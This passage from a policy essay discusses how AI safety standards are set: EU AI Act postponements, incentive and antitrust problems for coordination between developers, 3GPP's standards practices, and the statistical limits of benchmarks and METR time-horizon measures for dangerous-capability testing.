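People outside the committee have also questioned how open the work is. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received one about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency. The two standards bodies say the committee has involved small businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations, and that no earlier European AI standards work has had such broad participation.

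#### Why the EU postponed the duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one of several reasons the EU postponed some duties. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites delays in other guidance and in setting up national enforcement authorities, and argues that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) connects the proposal to the Commission's broader aim of making European companies more competitive by reducing regulatory burdens. The EU might therefore have postponed the duties even if the standards had been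 ready.

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law replaced this link with fixed dates. Under the original proposal, a company that helped write the standards could have delayed its own legal duties by slowing the work. Fixed dates remove most of the incentive to do so, although companies have seen the EU move a fixed date once.

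These standards also barely cover the most advanced models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

#### What explains the difference

MCP's developers also faced rapid change in AI, so that can't be the whole reason the European standards were late. Incentives probably explain part of the difference. Companies that used MCP could sell more useful products straight away, while the European standards help companies meet duties that many of them would rather postpone.

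However, the two projects also had different tasks and procedures. MCP's engineers can test whether two programs exchange messages correctly. The European committee has to decide what counts as adequate protection for people's safety and rights, and it needs agreement from many more groups. Even with commercial incentives as strong as MCP's, the committee would probably have taken longer.

### What could change the incentives

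In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer gains 1 by skipping the safety measure. A penalty or reward worth more than 1 would therefore make adoption the better choice, whatever the other developer does. The public gains 10 from each adoption, so the penalty could be much smaller than the harm it prevents.

#### Law

A legal requirement is the most direct way to create that penalty, because it applies to developers that would never volunteer. But a government has to know what to require, and Amodei argues that laws written too early can impose pointless work while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

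Anthropic has an interest in lighter rules, but transparency could still help in the assurance game, because each developer would have better evidence of what the others are doing. It helps less in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer can publish a weak procedure, follow it and still save money.

#### Liability and insurance

Courts could also lead both developers in the example to adopt the measure by making any developer that skipped it pay more than a tenth of the public's expected losses. A common standard would help a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. But injured people would first have to prove that the developer caused the harm. The worst accidents could also cost more than a company is worth, which would leave it with too little reason to prevent them.

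Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that follow a standard. In the example, a discount worth more than 1 would be enough. To set the discount, insurers need to estimate how much the standard reduces losses, but they have little experience of serious AI accidents to draw on. They may also exclude the most extreme accidents from their policies.

#### Procurement

Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that don't follow a standard. Mobile operators have this kind of influence over equipment makers. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI customers are spread across many industries, so few of them can insist on a standard. A government that bought a lot of AI might be an exception.

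Customers would also need a certificate they could trust. Developers update their models often, so a certificate for a particular model could soon be out of date. Certifying the whole organisation, as with ISO/IEC 42001, avoids this problem but gives customers less information about any one model.

#### The Frontier Model Forum and government institutes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, can write guidance quickly because it works closely with the companies that will use it. This makes it useful for measures that developers would adopt if they trusted each other to do the same. It is less likely to agree on measures that would leave all its members worse off, however much the public would gain.

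Government AI safety institutes don't have that conflict of interest. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that they are well placed to help because they have technical staff and can bring together industry, academia and government. It considers a group made up of the governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, a group that adds China, and one open to all countries.

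In the assurance game, even one major developer outside the agreement can make the others unwilling to adopt a costly measure. That is a strong argument for including every country with a leading developer, even though a larger group would probably take longer to agree on the first version. An institute's tests and advice carry no penalties, so they would work best alongside a law or a large customer's requirements.

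### Antitrust limits on agreements between developers

An agreement that solves the prisoner's dilemma can look like a cartel, because competitors promise each other not to do something profitable. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

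The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when leaders of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's proposals. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

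These are allegations, and companies can express similar views in public without making an agreement. The plaintiffs object to a private deal, but they accept that each company may slow down by itself, ask for regulation or seek an exemption from antitrust law.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue for structured safety talks without an exemption.

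#### 3GPP's safeguards

Like AI developers, 3GPP's members compete with one another, and chairs remind them at meetings that competition law applies. Open membership, public documents and separate royalty negotiations also reduce the antitrust risk.

3GPP's members agree on how equipment should communicate, but each company still decides what to sell, when and at what price. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally accept voluntary standards if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent and the standard is available on fair terms.

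AI developers could follow this approach for many safety standards. A public, voluntary method for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks would leave each developer free to decide when to release its models. Such a method would be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases.

The hardest cases are standards that bar developers from releasing a model until it passes a test. These could prevent serious harm, but they also limit what companies sell, and a safety purpose may not be enough to justify that under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices might lead to unsafe work. A safety test differs from a ban on price competition, so the case doesn't settle the question, but it gives developers a reason to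 be cautious.

A voluntary standard that leaves developers more freedom is easier to defend under antitrust law, but it does less to stop them from skipping an expensive measure. A government could avoid this conflict by requiring the measure and using the developers' standard to define the test for it.

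## Which 3GPP practices could serve AI safety standards

An organisation writing AI safety standards could adopt 3GPP's fixed dates, separate stages and small permanent staff fairly easily. Paid delegates and agreed tests would be harder to copy, because few organisations pay for independent experts on AI safety and researchers still disagree about how to measure many dangers.

### Dates, stages and votes

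Fixed dates work in 3GPP because most features are optional and members know when the next release will come. Much of AI safety also divides into separate parts, so a committee could publish a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks before finishing one for biological weapons. The European committee for high-risk AI has less freedom to postpone topics, because its standards have to cover the duties in the AI Act.

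Postponing a safety test can do more harm than postponing a mobile feature. If 3GPP delays a way of saving energy, networks use more electricity for another year or two, but if a safety body delays its biology test, developers can keep releasing models that nobody has checked. A temporary rule could limit the damage by requiring each developer to publish which test it used instead and what it found, until the common test is ready. The people writing the common test would then have several real methods to compare.

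3GPP's three stages also fit safety testing quite well. Stage 1 could list the dangers that developers must test for, stage 2 could set out who runs the tests and who sees the results, and stage 3 could specify the tasks and scoring. People who have never run a model could contribute to stage 1, whereas at present they often have to start with the technical details. In March 2026, for example, civil rights and civil society groups sent a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to NIST, the US standards institute. A separate requirements stage would let such groups argue about which harms to measure before engineers choose the method.

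The stages work only if engineers can eventually meet the requirements. A committee could easily agree that a model must not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, years before anyone had a reliable test for it. An AI standards body could borrow 3GPP's study items and freeze a requirement only after a study had found at least one workable test. The temporary rule would apply until then.

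If a standards body votes when consensus fails, people need to accept its membership as fair. Existing AI bodies have no obvious membership to use, since ISO votes by country and the Frontier Model Forum represents companies. If a new body split its votes equally among developers, governments and independent experts, any group that voted together could block a proposal under 3GPP's 71 percent rule, because the other two would have only 67 percent. Under a 60 percent rule, any two groups could outvote the third.

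But governments and independent experts could then pass a rule that every developer opposed, and the developers could ignore it unless a law or a large customer required it. The vote would be more useful when one or two developers hold out against the rest, which is also when it helps 3GPP most.

### Delegates, staff and documents

Full-time delegates need an employer that gains from sending them. The leading AI developers could afford to send delegates to formal standards meetings but have had little reason to. Many civil society groups have a reason to attend but lack the money. Governments could pay independent experts directly or fund them through a levy on developers. At $250,000 per expert, 20 experts would cost $5 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

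Finding the experts may be harder than paying them, because developers want to hire the same people. An expert who hopes to work for a developer may also hesitate to oppose it in a meeting.

A shared secretariat is probably the easiest practice to copy, since 3GPP's technical groups manage with about 16 support officers. One possible host is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten governments and government bodies founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and it includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. It has since changed its name and concentrated on the science of evaluation, so its priorities can shift with those of its members. A secretariat whose staff are employed by several organisations, as in 3GPP, would depend less on any one government.

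3GPP's practice of publishing its documents carries over only partly to AI safety. NIST publishes the suggestions it receives on its draft AI standards, much as 3GPP publishes contributions, but the evidence behind safety decisions is less open. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence.

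Governments also withhold documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing programme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

AI tests also need some secrecy that phone tests don't. A model that has seen the questions in training may score higher than it should, and a detailed test about weapons could teach its readers something dangerous. A standards body could publish its methods, scoring rules and members' proposals while an independent evaluator kept the questions secret. NIST has begun to work this way in some areas, with a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, so a second evaluator should check a sample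 of its work.

### Test specifications and the measurement problem

3GPP's test specifications work because engineers agree on what to measure. Two laboratories checking whether a phone's signal stays within a limit should get nearly the same answer. AI safety may lack such agreement. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

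Recent work has made the most progress on how to run a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises outside evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, bring out the model's best performance and check automatic grading against human judgement. But it covers only existing tests that a computer can score, and leaves out tests of AI agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave.

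It also leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with a resource such as an internet search. A standard on dangerous capabilities would need most of what it leaves out. NIST started on uplift in November 2026 with a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

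Even a simple score needs careful reporting. If a model completes 30 of 50 tasks, its score is 60 percent, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the test can't show that the model is above a limit of 50 percent. With 200 tasks, the margin would shrink to about 7 points. NIST has tried more precise statistical methods on 22 advanced models and three common benchmarks. Such methods can show how certain a score is, but even a precise score is a poor guide to danger if the test uses the wrong questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also raises the problem of AI agents' reliability, since an average score can hide how inconsistently an agent performs.

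METR's time horizon shows that a partly reliable measure can still be useful. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test for the possible bias that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks.

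These results make a fixed limit hard to defend. If a standard banned the release of models with a horizon above 100 hours, a model measured at exactly 100 might really have a horizon of 43 or 230 hours. A rule based on change would be more reliable. For instance, a developer might have to repeat all its safety tests whenever its best model's horizon had doubled since the last round. An error that affected both measurements equally would cancel out.

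The measurement objection is therefore strong against numerical pass marks but much weaker against rules for testing and reporting. Common reporting rules might help researchers develop better measures by letting them compare results from different developers.

### Keeping up with AI's progress

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, 3GPP's usual interval between releases, making them 32 times as long. If the doubling time were off by up to 10 percent, the increase would be between 23-fold and 47-fold.

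A 32-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 32 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress may also be uneven between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

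AI performance on real work may lag further behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is a little over five doublings. If real-world performance grew as fast as benchmark performance, it would be about a year and a half behind, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. A standards body might therefore have more time than the benchmarks suggest, though counting on that extra time would be unwise for misuse that resembles a programming task, such as a cyberattack.

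Rapid AI progress makes tests obsolete sooner than the rules for testing. Once most models get nearly every question right, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

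The best public models already reach about 27 hours of human working time on METR's newer tasks. If that grew 32-fold, a matching task would take a person 864 hours, or nearly six months at 1,800 working hours a year. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 86,400 hours, or 48 person-years. A standard that required human comparisons could therefore become unaffordable within one 3GPP release interval. Evaluators would then have to estimate more of the human times or compare models with one another.

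A standard could require a developer to test its strongest model before release on tasks the model hasn't seen, and to report how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. These rules would make just as much sense if models went from being able to work for an hour to being able to work for a month.

#### 3GPP's own rules for AI

3GPP has taken a similar approach to AI inside mobile networks. It leaves the models unspecified and concentrates on managing them, and 3GPP (2025) lists switching them on and off among its priorities. For example, if a base station uses AI to predict the best direction for a radio beam, 3GPP can specify how the network detects that the predictions have got worse and turns the model off, while leaving the manufacturer free to replace the model at any time.

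Ngo and colleagues call this approach an unproven bet. In one planned use, an AI model in the phone compresses information about the radio signal and another in the network reconstructs it. If the two models come from different companies, they may not work together even if both companies follow the standard, so 3GPP's members are running trials on training such pairs. Ngo and colleagues also report that 3GPP's groups first adopted AI separately, each with its own terms and assumptions, and later had to align them. An AI safety body could save time by agreeing on its terms first.

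Relying on monitoring after release is riskier for AI safety than for mobile networks. A network operator soon notices a poor beam prediction model because connections get worse, and it can switch the model off and go back to an older method. A dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until somebody misuses it. The developer can then withdraw the model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Rules for monitoring a model after release therefore can't replace tests beforehand, especially if the developer plans to let anyone download it.

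### A yearly release of testing rules

Suppose a new body publishes rules every January for testing and reporting dangerous capabilities. Each release takes 18 months to write, so work on the next one starts six months before the current one comes out. The table shows how old each part would be when the next release replaced it, and how much time horizons would grow over that period if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

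| Part | When the body freezes it | Age when replaced | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: which dangers and models to test | 12 months before release | 24 months | About 100-fold |
| Roles: who tests, with what access | 8 months before release | 20 months | 47-fold |
| Test methods and report template | 3 months before release | 15 months | 18-fold |
| Test questions and tasks | Never; evaluators replace them every quarter | Up to 3 months | 1.8-fold |

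Even with a release every year, the requirements would be two years old by the time new ones replaced them, so they should not depend on what current models can do. A requirement to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks could easily stay useful for two years, but a particular set of hacking tasks might be outdated within one.

The first release could include cyberattack tests, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. It could also include a common report template. In it, each developer would state which version of the model it tested, what tools the model had, how much effort went into bringing out the model's abilities, and the margin of error in the results. An outside evaluator would add what it could not examine.

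The body would probably have to defer uplift studies in biology, since NIST's guidance on uplift is still a draft. Meanwhile, developers would report whatever biology tests they ran themselves. The body could also defer tests of how a model tends to behave and any score that would bar a model from release. After publication, it would accept only urgent corrections, such as a fix for a faulty grading program.

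This plan could fail in several ways even if every deadline were met. For example, a developer that makes little effort to bring out a model's abilities will get a reassuring result. The report template would reveal some of this, but an independent evaluator should also repeat part of the testing with its own methods.

The dangers that are hardest to test might also be left out of one release after another. Ngo and colleagues find that 3GPP tends to keep techniques that it can test across manufacturers. That is sensible for radio features, which nobody has to use, but an AI safety body that applied the same rule would drop the dangers it understood least. The body could instead allow a test to be postponed at most twice, after which a government institute would set a provisional one.

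Developers might also rush models out in December to avoid new rules in January. The standards body could remove most of the benefit of rushing by applying each release of the standard to every model still on sale three months later.

A developer could follow every rule in a safety standard, report that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. The report would at least warn governments and customers, who could then act on it. If they didn't, yearly releases of the standard would produce better information about dangerous models but wouldn't keep any of them off the market.

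### Faster routes that already exist

ISO has a fast-track procedure that skips most of the drafting. A national member can submit a finished standard from another organisation, and the other members vote on it. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission also accepts specifications from approved outside organisations in this way. An industry group with a mature AI test could use either route.

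The procedure is best known for a dispute over Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. Ecma, an industry association, submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, in December 2006. It failed its first ballot in September 2007 and passed in 2008, after a five-day meeting where delegates voted on most of the proposed changes without discussing them. Four countries' standards bodies appealed without success. The fast track saved drafting time, but it gave other members little chance to reshape a long text that one company had largely designed.

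ISO can also issue a publicly available specification, a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full standard and lasts at most six years. It published one on the safety of automated driving functions in 2019 and replaced it with a full standard in 2022. In December 2024, it published another on AI safety in road vehicles. This route suits AI better than the fast track because companies can try a specification before it becomes a full standard. But carmakers already work under strict safety rules, so their willingness to use such documents doesn't show that AI developers would do the same.

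NIST is trying to speed up the start of the standards process. In March 2025, it announced "zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards that it writes with public input and hands to a standards body. Dunietz, who leads the work, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people involved in AI standards had asked for both faster results and a wider range of experts.

The results so far are modest. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the first complete draft in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. The draft covers what developers should publish about their models and data. At that point, the draft on testing was still an outline, and NIST doesn't intend it to cover specific test methods.

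If a standards body accepted the documentation draft in early 2027 and took 18 months, ISO's shortest normal timetable, the standard would appear in mid-2028, more than three years after the project began. Later drafts may go faster, since NIST had to set up the process and choose topics for this one, but there is no evidence yet that the project saves time.

Government institutes have produced guidance faster. NIST stopped taking comments on its draft about automated tests on 31 March 2026, and by July the international network had published guidance for outside evaluators that built on the draft. The UK's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, free software that comes with many public tests, so different evaluators can run the same ones.

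Voluntary guidance can be quick to produce partly because it needs less agreement than a standard. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes the agency's voluntary guidelines from standards, which recognised bodies approve by consensus. Guidance can also leave many choices to its users. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for example, helps each organisation design its own assessment, so the framework is useful to many organisations but gives outsiders no common score to compare.

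Government institutes could also supply the detailed tests in the division of work that Roberts and Ziosi recommend. Members of the formal standards body would then have to accept that an institute might make the tests harder without asking them.

### Who gains from speed

Short deadlines favour organisations with staff ready to respond. NIST gave the public about seven weeks to comment on its first zero draft. A civil society expert with five hours a week for standards would have 35 hours to read it and reply, while a company expert working 80 hours a week would have 560. NIST was also taking comments on its framework for customised assessments for most of those seven weeks, so a small group had to divide its attention.

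Large developers also have an advantage if the process starts from existing text. They have the most advanced models and their own testing teams, so they can propose tests they already run. A smaller company would have to adapt to those tests, and a million-dollar test would take a much larger share of its budget. A standards body could reduce the burden by requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models.

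A slow process doesn't protect small organisations either, because they have to pay somebody to follow it for years. Predictable dates may help them more than extra time, by letting them save their few hours for the decisions that matter most to them. In the yearly release, those decisions would come in the first six months, when the body chooses which dangers developers must test for.
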